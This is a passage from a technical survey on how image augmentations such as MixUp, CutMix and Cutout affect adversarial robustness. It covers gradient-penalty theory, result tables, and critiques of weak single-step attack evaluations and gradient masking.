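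Yun and colleagues made those maps by showing the augmented images to an ordinary pretrained network, so the maps show how such a network reacts to each kind of image, not what a network learns from training on them.

Their localisation scores do come from networks trained with each method. In weakly supervised localisation, a network trains only on class labels and then has to indicate where the object is. The score is the share of images on which it succeeds. The tests used two architectures on ImageNet and CUB200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

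| Training | Birds, VGG | Birds, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.12% | 49.41% | 42.73% | 46.30% |
| MixUp | 41.73% | 49.30% | 42.54% | 45.84% |
| Cutout | 44.83% | 52.78% | 43.13% | 46.69% |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 54.81% | 43.45% | 47.25% |

CutMix beats Cutout, and Cutout beats the baseline, in all four columns. The gains range from 15 points for one network on birds to less than one point on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues say that MixUp worsens localisation because ambiguous images lead the network to focus on small, highly distinctive regions. That fits three of the four columns, but on birds the VGG network gained 4.6 points from MixUp.

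The ImageNet networks also served as the starting point for object detectors. With one detector, the standard score was 76.7 from the CutMix network, 75.6 from the baseline, 75.0 from Cutout and 73.9 from MixUp. CutMix also scored highest with a second detector, though the gaps were smaller. The localisation and occlusion results are the most convincing evidence on learned features, because they measure how full-size trained networks behave.

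### Blending as a penalty on steep gradients

The theory of MixUp deals mainly with how sharply the network's output changes around each training image, and little with features. That is closer to what an attacker exploits, since FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), a different group from MixUp's inventors, derived this theory in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*

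Take two classes, with *y* equal to 0 or 1, and a network with a single output *f*(*x*). The network's probability for class 1 is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), and the ordinary loss is

$$L(x, y) = \log\left(1 + e^{f(x)}\right) - y\,f(x)$$

Recall that MixUp's loss splits into two parts, one for each original label, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Averaged over all pairs of training images, the two parts are mirror images of each other, so it is enough to keep one of them and count each λ in proportion to its size. What remains is ordinary training with the original hard label *y*, on the shifted image

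$$\check{x} = x + a\,(r - x), \qquad a = 1 - \lambda$$

where *r* is a random training image. When MixUp's setting α is 1, *a* averages one third under the new weighting. MixUp with soft labels is therefore the same as keeping the label fixed and moving each image, on average, a third of the way towards some other training image.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Around *a* = 0,

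$$L(\check{x}, y) \approx L(x, y) + a\,(p - y)\,\nabla f \cdot (r - x) + \frac{a^2}{2}\Big[\,p(1-p)\big(\nabla f \cdot (r - x)\big)^2 + (p - y)\,(r - x)^{\top} \nabla^2 f\,(r - x)\Big]$$

Here ∇*f* is the gradient of the output with respect to the image, and ∇²*f* collects the second derivatives, which measure curvature. If the data have a mean of zero, averaging over *r* and *a* adds three terms to the ordinary loss for each training image:

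$$\mathbb{E}[a]\,(y - p)\,\nabla f \cdot x \;+\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\nabla f \cdot (r - x))^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2}\,(p - y)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r - x)^{\top} \nabla^2 f\,(r - x)\big]$$

For α = 1 the coefficients are 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12. The first two terms restrain the gradient. The second is large when the output changes steeply towards other training images, and it has the most weight where the network is unsure. The third term depends on curvature. It is zero for networks built from ReLU units, the common kind that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, because such networks have no curvature almost everywhere.

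MixUp's gradient penalty acts only in directions along which the training images differ. For linear models, Zhang, Deng and colleagues show that it reduces to a penalty on the weights scaled by the covariance of the data. Natural images vary a great deal in broad patterns of light and dark but very little in fine pixel-by-pixel chequerboards. MixUp therefore does little to reduce a network's sensitivity to such fine patterns, which an attacker can exploit.

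The expansion also assumes that *a* is small, but with α = 1 it is often 0.5 or more. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a two-layer network on a toy dataset of points in the plane, once with the true MixUp loss and once with the approximation, and the two losses stayed close. This supports the algebra but is little evidence that the approximation holds for deep networks trained on photographs.

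### From the penalty to a bound on adversarial loss

The same expansion applies to an attacker. If the attacker may move an image by at most η in L2 distance, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$L(x, y) + \eta\,|p - y|\,\|\nabla f\| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|^2$$

These terms resemble MixUp's. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, ∇*f* · *x* is equal to *f*(*x*). If the network classifies the image correctly, *y* − *p* and *f*(*x*) have the same sign, so MixUp's first term becomes

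$$\mathbb{E}[a]\,|y - p|\,\|\nabla f\|\,\|x\|\,|\cos(\nabla f, x)|$$

This is exactly the attacker's first term with

$$\eta = \mathbb{E}[a]\;\|x\|\;|\cos(\nabla f, x)|$$

MixUp's second term is at least as large as the attacker's for the same η. The approximate MixUp loss is therefore an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss, so a network that makes the first small also makes the second small. Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the smallest cosine over all training images to state one limit for the whole training set.

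The result depends on a number of conditions:

- There are two classes, and the loss is the logistic loss.
- The network is linear, or is a fully connected network with ReLU or max-pooling units.
- The data have a mean of zero, and no training image is shorter than a fixed length.
- The network already classifies every training image correctly.
- Second-order approximations stand in for both losses.

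The bound also concerns the training images, not new ones.

The guarantee covers L2 changes up to a limit η, which include every L-infinity change up to η/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the image. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of their range, so 8/255 is about 0.125 standard deviations. After normalisation, a typical image has length √*d*. With α = 1, the guarantee then reaches 8/255 only if the cosine between gradient and image is at least about 0.38, and a uniform guarantee needs this for every training image. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02.

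Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the smallest cosine between gradient and input for a small network on 100 random points in ten dimensions. It rose from 0.00002 before training to 0.061 afterwards, although some individual points exceeded 0.8. They expect the smallest cosine to rise once training accuracy reaches 100%, because the network can then lower its loss further by aligning gradients with images. Even if a CIFAR-10 network reached 0.061, the guarantee would cover perturbations of about 1.3/255.

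They claim protection only against small attacks, mostly single-step ones, and leave open whether MixUp combined with adversarial training would resist PGD. *GenLabel* (2022), which relabels MixUp images using generative models, proves a tighter bound than MixUp's for logistic regression, so the usual MixUp label is not the best choice even within this theory.

### The same penalty for CutMix

Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, extended the derivation to any method that mixes two images through a mask. Yun and Chun had also worked on CutMix. The gradient penalty becomes a sum over pairs of pixels, in which each pair *j*, *k* has a weight

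$$w_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - M_j)(1 - M_k)\big]$$

*M* is the mask, and 1 − *M*ⱼ is the share of pixel *j* that comes from the other image. In MixUp that share is 1 − λ everywhere, so every pair of pixels has the weight (1 − λ)². In CutMix the share is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, so the weight is the probability that the patch covers both pixels. A patch that covers one pixel usually covers its close neighbours too, but seldom or never covers distant pixels.

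The following weights are averages over all pairs at the given distance, for a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 0.75 and a 16 by 16 patch fully inside it.

| Distance between the two pixels | MixUp | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| the same pixel | 0.0625 | 0.250 |
| next to each other | 0.0625 | 0.242 |
| 8 columns apart, same row | 0.0625 | 0.167 |
| 8 columns and 8 rows apart | 0.0625 | 0.111 |
| 12 columns and 12 rows apart | 0.0625 | 0.040 |
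| 16 or more columns apart | 0.0625 | 0 |

The weights over all pixel pairs add up to the same total for both methods, but CutMix concentrates the penalty on nearby pixels, while MixUp spreads it evenly. CutMix therefore discourages large changes in a network's output when one compact region changes, and MixUp does so when the whole image shifts slightly towards another.

The approximation is much harder to justify for CutMix, because a Taylor expansion describes small changes and CutMix replaces every pixel in the patch. Park and colleagues checked the approximation with logistic regression on the same kind of toy data, where an "image" has only two values.

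Park and colleagues also tested the idea on larger networks. They trained networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and multiplied the gradients of pairs of pixels. With CutMix these products were small for pixels close together, as the theory predicts, but they draw no conclusion about accuracy from this. In a second experiment, they varied the size of the objects in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the training crops kept 80% to 100% of each picture, so that objects stayed small, CutMix beat MixUp, 64.4% to 58.3%. When the crops kept only 25% to 40%, so that objects filled the frame, MixUp beat CutMix, 67.7% to 67.0%. They had expected both results, reasoning that relations between nearby pixels matter more for small objects. The first gap is substantial, but the second is too small to support much of a conclusion.

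If the ideal weighting depends on the data, a compromise between MixUp and CutMix should often do well. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, accuracy was 76.73% without mixing, 77.21% with MixUp and 78.66% with CutMix. Two hybrids designed by Park and colleagues reached 79.25% and 79.17%. Alternating between MixUp and CutMix also reached 79.25%, so the gain does not depend on the hybrids' particular masks.

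The MixUp bound on adversarial loss also covers CutMix, under nearly the same assumptions. The attack size it guarantees for CutMix is the smaller of MixUp's guaranteed size and a second quantity, so it can never exceed MixUp's. CutMix networks are not necessarily less robust in practice, because a guarantee is only a minimum.

### What these accounts predict for robustness

Because of the gradient penalty, MixUp and CutMix should improve accuracy under FGSM even without adversarial training, most clearly at small perturbation limits. The gain should grow with the amount of blending. In the bound, the average shift E[*a*] is α/(2α + 1), which is 0.14 for α = 0.2, a third for α = 1, and never more than a half. The theory doesn't guarantee any gain under PGD at 8/255. A gain under FGSM that vanishes under PGD would be consistent with the theory, but it would also be a typical sign of gradient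 masking.

The feature accounts predict that relying on more of the image helps against some attacks but not others. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from four equally important patches instead of one, so the right class wins by four times the margin. An L-infinity attacker can perturb all four patches at once, which makes the largest possible effect of the attack four times as large too, so the network is no more robust. Under an L2 limit, the attacker has to divide the budget among the patches, and the effect only doubles. If the attacker can alter just one patch, the effect doesn't grow at all. In this simple linear picture, Cutout and CutMix should help most against attacks on part of the image and least against the usual 8/255 L-infinity attack.

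Robustness also depends on which additional features a network learns. Non-robust features predict the class well on clean images but reverse under a tiny perturbation. If the rare features that Cutout and CutMix bring in are non-robust, clean accuracy will rise while robust accuracy stays the same or falls. The next section covers a nearest-neighbour test for this. Blending might also harm robustness if robust networks depend on low-level features such as edges and texture, a hypothesis discussed with the experiments on adversarial training.

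In Oh and Yun's model, a network memorises the noise of images whose features it has failed to learn. Lee and colleagues similarly found that networks memorised hard images late in adversarial training. If the cause is the same, Cutout, Random Erasing and CutMix should reduce robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints. They may not raise robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, because little memorisation has taken place by then.

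## Using the operations without adversarial training

Augmentation alone does not defend a normally trained classifier. In a 2025 comparison on CIFAR-10, the best of the operations tested gave a network about 6% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack, whereas adversarial training typically reaches about 50%. Several well-known papers report large robustness gains from MixUp and CutMix, but most of those gains come from tests with attacks that take a single gradient step. Much of the rest comes from soft labels, which can keep an attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist. CropShift has no results outside adversarial training.

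### The claims in the MixUp and CutMix papers

When Zhang and colleagues introduced MixUp in 2017, they listed robustness to adversarial examples among its benefits. They trained three 101-layer residual networks on ImageNet, two with standard training and one with MixUp, and allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. One attack was FGSM and the other took ten equal steps. In the white-box tests they computed the attack on the network under test. In the black-box tests they computed it on one plain network, then showed the resulting images to the other plain network and to the MixUp network. They reported errors, which convert to these robust accuracies:

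| Attack at 4/255 | Standard training | MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| White-box, ten steps | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Black-box, one step | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Black-box, ten steps | 42.7% | 59.1% |

Zhang and colleagues described the MixUp network as 2.7 times more robust under the white-box FGSM attack, which is the ratio of 24.8 to 9.3. They also acknowledged that neither network withstood a ten-step attack. Under that attack, the right class was among the MixUp network's top five guesses 4.2% of the time, slightly less often than the other network's 6.6%.

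The black-box gain of 16 points looks better but is hard to interpret. Adversarial images made on one network fool another more easily when the two have learned similar things. The second plain network was trained the same way as the network that produced the images, and the MixUp network was not. An attacker who trained a substitute network with MixUp would probably fool the MixUp network more often.

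Two years later, Yun and colleagues tested CutMix on a 50-layer ImageNet network against FGSM at 8/255, twice the usual perturbation limit for that dataset. Robust accuracy was 8.2% for the baseline, 11.5% with Cutout, 24.4% with MixUp and 31.0% with CutMix. They concluded that CutMix significantly improves robustness to adversarial attacks, but they ran only single-step attacks.

The baseline figure itself suggests that the test was weak. A single FGSM step at 8/255 left this 50-layer network with 8.2% accuracy, while ten steps at 4/255 left the plain 101-layer network of Zhang and colleagues with 0.1%. A larger limit can never make a given network more robust. The two networks differ in depth, but FGSM very likely missed adversarial examples for most of the images it counted as robust.

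### One step against ten on CIFAR-10

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, ran one-step and ten-step attacks on the same set of networks. They trained a wide residual network with 34 layers, WRN-34-10, for 100 epochs with each of ten published augmentations. Besides FGSM and PGD they used CW, an attack that works on the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, and a pixel attack that uses no gradients and changes very few pixels. The rows that concern the operations covered here are:

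| CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 91.13% | 4.60% | 0.43% | 1.77% | 16.28% |
| Random Erasing | 92.07% | 5.59% | 0.80% | 2.23% | 28.45% |
| MixUp | 90.85% | 21.43% | 6.22% | 11.38% | 23.43% |
| CutMix | 90.55% | 23.43% | 4.89% | 12.19% | 39.07% |

Random Erasing barely changes accuracy under any gradient attack. MixUp and CutMix gain 17 and 19 points under FGSM, but only 6 and 4 under PGD. Park and colleagues' two hybrids of MixUp and CutMix did best among the mixing methods under PGD, at 12.8% and 13.7%, which is still far too low for a usable defence.

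The gap between FGSM and PGD comes from the shape of the loss around an image. Suppose the correct class scores 1.0 higher than the next-highest class at the original image. Along the FGSM direction, this margin falls to −0.2 at a distance of 3/255 and recovers to 0.5 at 8/255. FGSM takes a single step to 8/255, where the network classifies the image correctly, so the image counts as robust. PGD with steps of 1/255 reaches 3/255 after three steps and finds the error. It can also change direction between steps, so it can find adversarial examples that don't lie on the FGSM line.

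The house-number dataset SVHN gives a harsher verdict on mixing:

| Training | SVHN, FGSM | SVHN, PGD | CIFAR-100, FGSM | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 38.78% | 9.78% | 2.81% | 5.98% |
| Random Erasing | 58.22% | 15.46% | 4.54% | 4.86% |
| MixUp | 53.64% | 1.36% | 7.53% | 15.15% |
| CutMix | 62.26% | 5.35% | 8.41% | 13.92% |

On SVHN, MixUp raises accuracy under FGSM by 15 points but lowers it under PGD by 8. CutMix raises it by 23 points under FGSM and lowers it by 4 under PGD. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have wrongly concluded that mixing helps. Random Erasing raises accuracy on this dataset under both attacks, by 19 points under FGSM and 6 under PGD.

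However, anomalies in these tables limit the conclusions they can support. On CIFAR-100, the plain network scores higher under PGD than under FGSM, and the MixUp network scores twice as high under PGD, although ten steps within the same limit should do at least as much damage as one. Wang and colleagues' adversarial training baseline on CIFAR-10 also reached 48.95% under FGSM and 68.00% under PGD. They attribute the high PGD score to training on the same ten-step attack. That might explain a strong result, but not one 19 points above the single-step result. The PGD score is also well above the 50% that Mądry and colleagues measured with seven steps.

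The reversal occurs in plain, mixed and adversarially trained networks, so the most likely cause is the attack's settings, such as a smaller limit or very short steps for PGD. Wang and colleagues do not state the perturbation limit of their test attacks, though they trained their own defence, described below, at 0.03 (close to 8/255). The CW attack also looks unreliable on SVHN, where the CutMix network keeps 59.37% accuracy under CW but 5.35% under PGD.

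The choice of network mattered more than the choice of augmentation. A plain 18-layer network in the same paper scored 26.52% under FGSM and 20.93% under PGD, and its PGD score was higher than the wide network's with any of the ten augmentations. All the wide networks are also fairly weak on clean images. Plain training reached 91.13%, about five points below the similar network that DeVries and Taylor used as their baseline for Cutout, and MixUp and CutMix slightly lowered clean accuracy instead of raising it. Large gaps within one column are informative, but the absolute numbers don't carry over to other papers.

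### Soft labels: robustness or gradient masking?

MixUp and CutMix change the picture and also soften the label. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by testing each augmentation with and without soft labels. For the methods that normally keep the label, they added softening. For MixUp and CutMix, they removed it. The results are robust accuracies under FGSM on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Without soft labels | With soft labels |
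|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4.60% | 16.67% |
| Random Erasing | 5.59% | 41.56% |
| MixUp | 3.91% | 21.14% |
| CutMix | 14.52% | 21.14% |

Without soft labels, MixUp is no better than plain training, and CutMix keeps about half of its gain. With soft labels, the entries for MixUp and CutMix are identical, including a clean accuracy of 90.85%, so one row is probably a copying error. CutMix scores 23.43% in the main comparison.

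Random Erasing with soft labels scores almost twice as high as either mixing method. Scores for three other augmentations, which apply random sequences of edits such as rotation and colour changes, rose from 4–6% to 41–44%. Wang and colleagues credit the soft labels with smoothing the decision boundary. They also argue that robustness comes from combining diverse augmentations, since no single one achieves much.

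It is suspicious that a change of label multiplies robust accuracy by seven with no extra computation. In another table from the same paper, a Random Erasing network with the same clean accuracy (92.38%) and the same FGSM accuracy (41.56%) reaches only 19.18% under ten-step PGD, so more than half of its apparent robustness disappears. It is unclear whether a better attack would remove the rest.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already reported that experiment on the same architecture and dataset, at 8/255 and without any of the five operations. Label smoothing is the simplest kind of soft label. With *K* classes and a smoothing factor α, the target is 1 − α + α/*K* for the correct class and α/*K* for every other class. They used α = 0.9, which looked most robust under PGD. On CIFAR-10 this gives the correct class 0.19 and each of the others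 0.09, so the label only slightly favours the correct class. The table compares the resulting network with one that had ordinary adversarial training.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.83% | 94.74% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.32% | 64.01% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.24% | 74.83% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 51.14% | 73.15% |
| PGD with 18 restarts, each aimed at a different class | 50.34% | 25.02% |
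| APGD with cross-entropy (one part of AutoAttack) | 49.35% | 6.86% |
| ODI, 20 restarts from deliberately varied starting points | 49.13% | 0.15% |

Up to the 40-step row, label smoothing appears to beat adversarial training by a wide margin. Its accuracy collapses under the next three attacks, while the adversarially trained network loses only two points. Label smoothing's accuracy had already risen by almost eleven points when the attack went from 10 steps to 20, which was a warning sign. Fu and colleagues halved the step length when they doubled the number of steps, and they explain the rise by saying that longer steps are better at escaping a wrong direction.

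Their analysis also shows why the labels have this effect. With ordinary labels, the network can always lower its loss by widening the gap between its output for the correct class and its outputs for the others. With smoothed labels there is a best gap. If all wrong classes are equal, it is

$$m = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}$$

which is 4.5 for α = 0.1 and 0.75 for α = 0.9, but infinite for α = 0. Training therefore squeezes the outputs into a narrow range. In their measurements, outputs ran from −5 to 15 with ordinary labels and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9. They illustrate the consequence with a single input value. The outputs become so flat that the direction in which the correct class loses ground may lead to no decision boundary within the limit. An attack that follows the gradient then gets stuck, even where another starting point would have led to an adversarial example.

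Others had interpreted the same squeeze as a defence. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, used a linear approximation, in which an FGSM-like attack of size ε turns class *y* into class *k* when

$$\varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1 \;\ge\; z_y - z_k$$

where *z* are the network's outputs. Label smoothing reduces the gradient difference on the left, so they concluded that the attacker needs a larger ε, at least for gradient-based attacks. But smoothing also shrinks the difference between the outputs on the right. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten shrinks both sides tenfold and leaves every prediction and every adversarial example where it was. Small gradients only help if they shrink by more than the lead of the correct class does.

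Gradient masking can also inflate measured robustness in adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that label smoothing has this effect in a deliberately flawed defence, which combines it with one-step adversarial training from a larger random start.

The 41.56% for Random Erasing could still reflect real robustness, because Fu and colleagues used very heavy smoothing and found a marked effect under PGD only above a factor of 0.3. But a network with essentially no robustness scored 75% under PGD in their tests, so 19% under PGD is not evidence of a defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist for such evaluations, which includes attacks adapted to the defence, several kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged. Wang and colleagues used several attacks, but not AutoAttack,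 and reported no restarts or convergence checks for the soft-label networks.

The same reservation applies to Wang and colleagues' own defence, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter, a small network that learns to add harmful perturbations to images by attacking classifiers with randomly reset weights. They then freeze it and use it as one more augmentation. Combined with Random Erasing, a third augmentation and soft labels, it gave 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% under PGD. (Another of their tables gives 51.17% for what seems to be the same network.) Its clean accuracy is higher than the RobustBench leaderboard's average and its robust accuracy somewhat lower, but the leaderboard uses AutoAttack rather than PGD. If the result held up under AutoAttack, the Augmenter would be a remarkable way to avoid the extra computation of adversarial training, but the evidence doesn't yet show that.

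### Each operation alone and with ordinary edits

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* that earlier papers always tested operations such as MixUp on top of classic edits such as flips, and with one fixed share of augmented images. Any gain could therefore have come from the classic edits.

They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, applying each operation to training images at ten probabilities from 10% to 100%, and averaged three runs for each setting. They tested each operation alone and combined with a random mix of rotation, colour changes and horizontal flips. The baseline had no augmentation. They attacked the networks with PGD at an L-infinity limit of 1/255 and an L2 limit of 0.1. They chose these weak attacks because they were just strong enough to show differences between the networks.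 Even so, the plotted error rates under attack on CIFAR-10 range from about 50% to 95%.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues summarise the changes relative to the baseline in words and arrows:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Effect of the augmentation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp alone | much lower | slightly lower | strong |
| CutMix alone | much lower | much higher | strong |
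| Cutout alone | slightly lower | slightly higher | negligible |
| Classic edits alone | much higher | much higher | small |
| Classic edits and MixUp | slightly higher | much higher | small |
| Classic edits and CutMix | slightly higher | much higher | small |
| Classic edits and Cutout | much higher | much higher | negligible |

For MixUp and CutMix alone, robustness fell further as the share of augmented images grew. This trend is more convincing than a comparison of networks with and without the operation, because a chance difference between two training recipes would not usually grow steadily with that share.

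Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer operations improve robustness only in combination with classic edits such as flips and rotations. In their table, however, classic edits alone give a large gain, and adding MixUp or CutMix seems to reduce it to a small one. Adding Cutout leaves it about the same. Nearly everyone already flips and rotates images, so the useful comparison is with classic edits alone, and neither MixUp nor CutMix improves on them.

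Networks trained without augmentation tend to become extremely confident, and PGD with the cross-entropy loss fails on such networks. Soft labels limit this confidence. PGD may therefore have overestimated the robustness of the network trained without augmentation and exaggerated the harm from MixUp. Testing with AutoAttack would settle this.

**Roughness.** To find out why the networks differ, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured how often a random nudge changes a prediction. For each of *s* test images they drew *n* random points *y*ᵢⱼ at exactly the distance ε from the image *x*ᵢ and computed

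$$\hat r = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(y_{ij})\big]$$

which is the average share of nudges that change the network's answer. They sampled only the surface of the allowed region because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Networks with a high score were also more vulnerable to PGD, and raising the share of MixUp images affected the score strongly, while for classic edits it hardly mattered.

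The measure is seriously limited because its scores are tiny. On CIFAR-10 they lie between about 0.3% and 1%, whereas PGD changes the answer for at least half of the images within the same distance. Random noise misses nearly all the directions that an attacker would use, so the score may mostly reflect how many test images lie very close to a decision boundary. The score correlates with vulnerability across these networks, but that doesn't show that roughness causes the vulnerability. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the theory that MixUp penalises steep gradients, since that penalty should have helped most at perturbation limits this small.

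**Robust and non-robust features.** The other measurement tests whether augmented images resemble the patterns that attackers exploit. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier made two artificial datasets from the CIFAR-10 images. One keeps only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and the other only what an ordinary network responds to. The second holds the non-robust features, which can be meaningless to people.

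The test works as follows:

1. Take 10,000 images with robust features, 10,000 with non-robust features and 10,000 augmented training images.
2. Pass them all through a pretrained VGG network, a standard image classifier, and collect its internal activations, 124,928 numbers per image.
3. Reduce these to the 100 directions in which the images vary most (principal component analysis).
4. For every augmented image, find the nearest other image and record whether it comes from the robust set, the non-robust set or the augmented set itself.

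MixUp and CutMix images had the most neighbours in the non-robust set. Cutout images had fewer, and images with classic edits had the fewest. Adding classic edits to any operation moved its images away from the non-robust set. The order of neighbour counts matches the order of vulnerability, and it fits the concern from the feature-learning theory that the extra features CutMix teaches may be non-robust.

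This evidence is still indirect because the test examines the training images, not the networks trained on them, so it can't show which features a network ended up using. The distances come from a VGG network, and another network might group the images differently. An operation that leaves the same visible mark on many images, such as the blank corners after a rotation, might also make those images each other's nearest neighbours, instead of images in either reference set. Most augmented images were closer to non-robust than to robust features. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues expected this because none of the operations uses adversarial directions.

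### Why the studies disagree

A test from November 2026 removes most of the doubt about attack strength. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied MixUp as a defence against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training photographs from a released network. MixUp worked well, cutting the attack's success rate from 85.9% to 10.9% on one network. They also ran AutoAttack to measure how much adversarial robustness was lost.

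The face classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on two datasets, FaceScrub with 530 people and CelebA with 1,000. MixUp was used with α = 2.5, so most images were fairly even blends. The limits on the adversarial perturbations were tiny. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.0005 is about 0.13/255 and 0.0025 is about 0.64/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean: plain → MixUp | Limit 0.0005: plain → MixUp | Limit 0.0025: plain → MixUp |
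|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 96.4% → 94.6% | 84.7% → 75.6% | 5.6% → 0.0% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 97.1% → 97.8% | 94.5% → 85.8% | 26.0% → 0.0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 91.8% → 87.7% | 70.7% → 58.9% | 3.7% → 0.0% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 89.9% → 89.3% | 84.3% → 73.7% | 18.7% → 0.0% |

MixUp lowered robust accuracy in all four cases at both limits. Lower clean accuracy does not explain the loss, since on FaceScrub the DenseNet became slightly more accurate on clean images and still lost nine points of robust accuracy at 0.0005. The result comes from fine-tuned face classifiers and a single, fairly strong MixUp setting, so it may not fully apply to networks trained from scratch. But it agrees with what Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found on CIFAR at 1/255, and AutoAttack is much less likely than plain PGD to overestimate robustness.

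The other studies fit quite well with this result. They differ mainly in the attack, and mixing looks worse under stronger attacks. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, MixUp and CutMix gain between 15 and 23 points under FGSM. Under a ten-step attack, the gain falls to 0.3 points on ImageNet and about 5 on CIFAR-10, and becomes a loss on SVHN. On faces, mixing loses 9 to 12 points under AutoAttack at the smaller limit.

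The studies also use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues trained both the plain and the mixed ImageNet networks with the usual crops and flips, so they measured what mixing adds to those edits. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues compared each operation with no augmentation, so they could report that MixUp with classic edits improves robustness even though the improvement seems to come from the classic edits.

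Much of the remaining gain comes from the labels. On CIFAR-10, MixUp's entire gain against FGSM disappears without its soft labels, and plain label smoothing can produce an even larger gain without changing the images. A claim that MixUp or CutMix helps a normally trained network should therefore include a result under AutoAttack and a control with the same classic edits and smoothed labels but no mixing.

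Random Erasing and Cutout, which hide a region and keep the ordinary label, changed robust accuracy by only a few points in either direction in most of these tests. The largest exception is Random Erasing on SVHN, and it comes from the tables with the anomalous PGD results. Against the pixel attack on CIFAR-10, however, Random Erasing gained 12 points and CutMix 23. That attack changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest alone, which is closer to the missing regions these networks trained on.

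### Corrupted and shifted images are a separate test

Papers from 2026 often use "robustness" to mean resistance to common corruptions or distribution shifts rather than to an attacker. Common corruptions, such as noise and blur, damage an image in ways that don't depend on the network. A distribution shift changes the kind of image, for instance from clear weather to fog. An adversarial perturbation is much smaller, but the attacker computes it against the particular network, so success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on another.

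*S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test side by side for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100. Its method pastes transformed patches of an image, blended with fractal patterns, back into the same image, and randomly alternates this with MixUp, CutMix and a third mixing method. The table also includes FMix, a version of CutMix that uses irregular shapes instead of rectangles.

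| Method | Clean | Corrupted images | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.45% | 46.66% | 11.76% |
| FMix | 78.91% | 50.58% | 11.65% |
| S²-FracMix | 82.74% | 53.84% | 27.48% |

FMix beats CutMix by four points on corrupted images and matches it under FGSM. FGSM is the only adversarial test, so the 27.48% has the same weakness as the early claims for MixUp and CutMix. The comparison also lacks a network trained without mixing, so it cannot show whether CutMix itself helps or harms.

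Results from Wang and colleagues show a similar split. CutMix was 19 points ahead of plain training under FGSM, but on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions it scored 43.41%, slightly below plain training's 44.01%. MixUp scored 51.67% on the corrupted images.

Landgraf and Ulrich tested street-scene networks on validation images with artificial fog added, but did not attack them. In the densest fog, CutMix raised the segmentation score of only two of six networks, one of them by just 0.001. As in clear weather, it usually improved the networks' uncertainty estimates, but that does not show whether an attacker can fool them.

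## Combining the operations with adversarial training

Adversarial training already makes a network withstand strong attacks, so augmentation is needed mainly to keep the network from memorising its training images. In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that Cutout and MixUp reduced robust overfitting, but the resulting networks were no better than those from early stopping. A year later, Rebuffi and colleagues gained three points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with CutMix when they averaged the weights during training, but without averaging, CutMix was no better than pad-and-crop.

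### The order of the steps

The augmentation goes in front of ordinary adversarial training. With CutMix and the ship and frog photographs, one training step runs like this:

1. Apply pad-and-crop to both photographs, then paste a patch of frog into the ship picture. (CropShift would take the place of pad-and-crop.)
2. Mix the labels to match, for example 0.75 ship and 0.25 frog. (Operations that keep the label skip this step.)
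3. Run PGD on the combined picture, typically for ten steps. The limit of 8/255 applies to the distance from the combined picture, not from either photograph.
4. Update the weights using the perturbed picture and the mixed label.
5. Update the running average of the weights.

At regular intervals, the program tests the averaged network under PGD on unaugmented held-out images and saves it if its robust accuracy is the highest so far. The strongest attack runs once, on the test set, after the checkpoint has been chosen.

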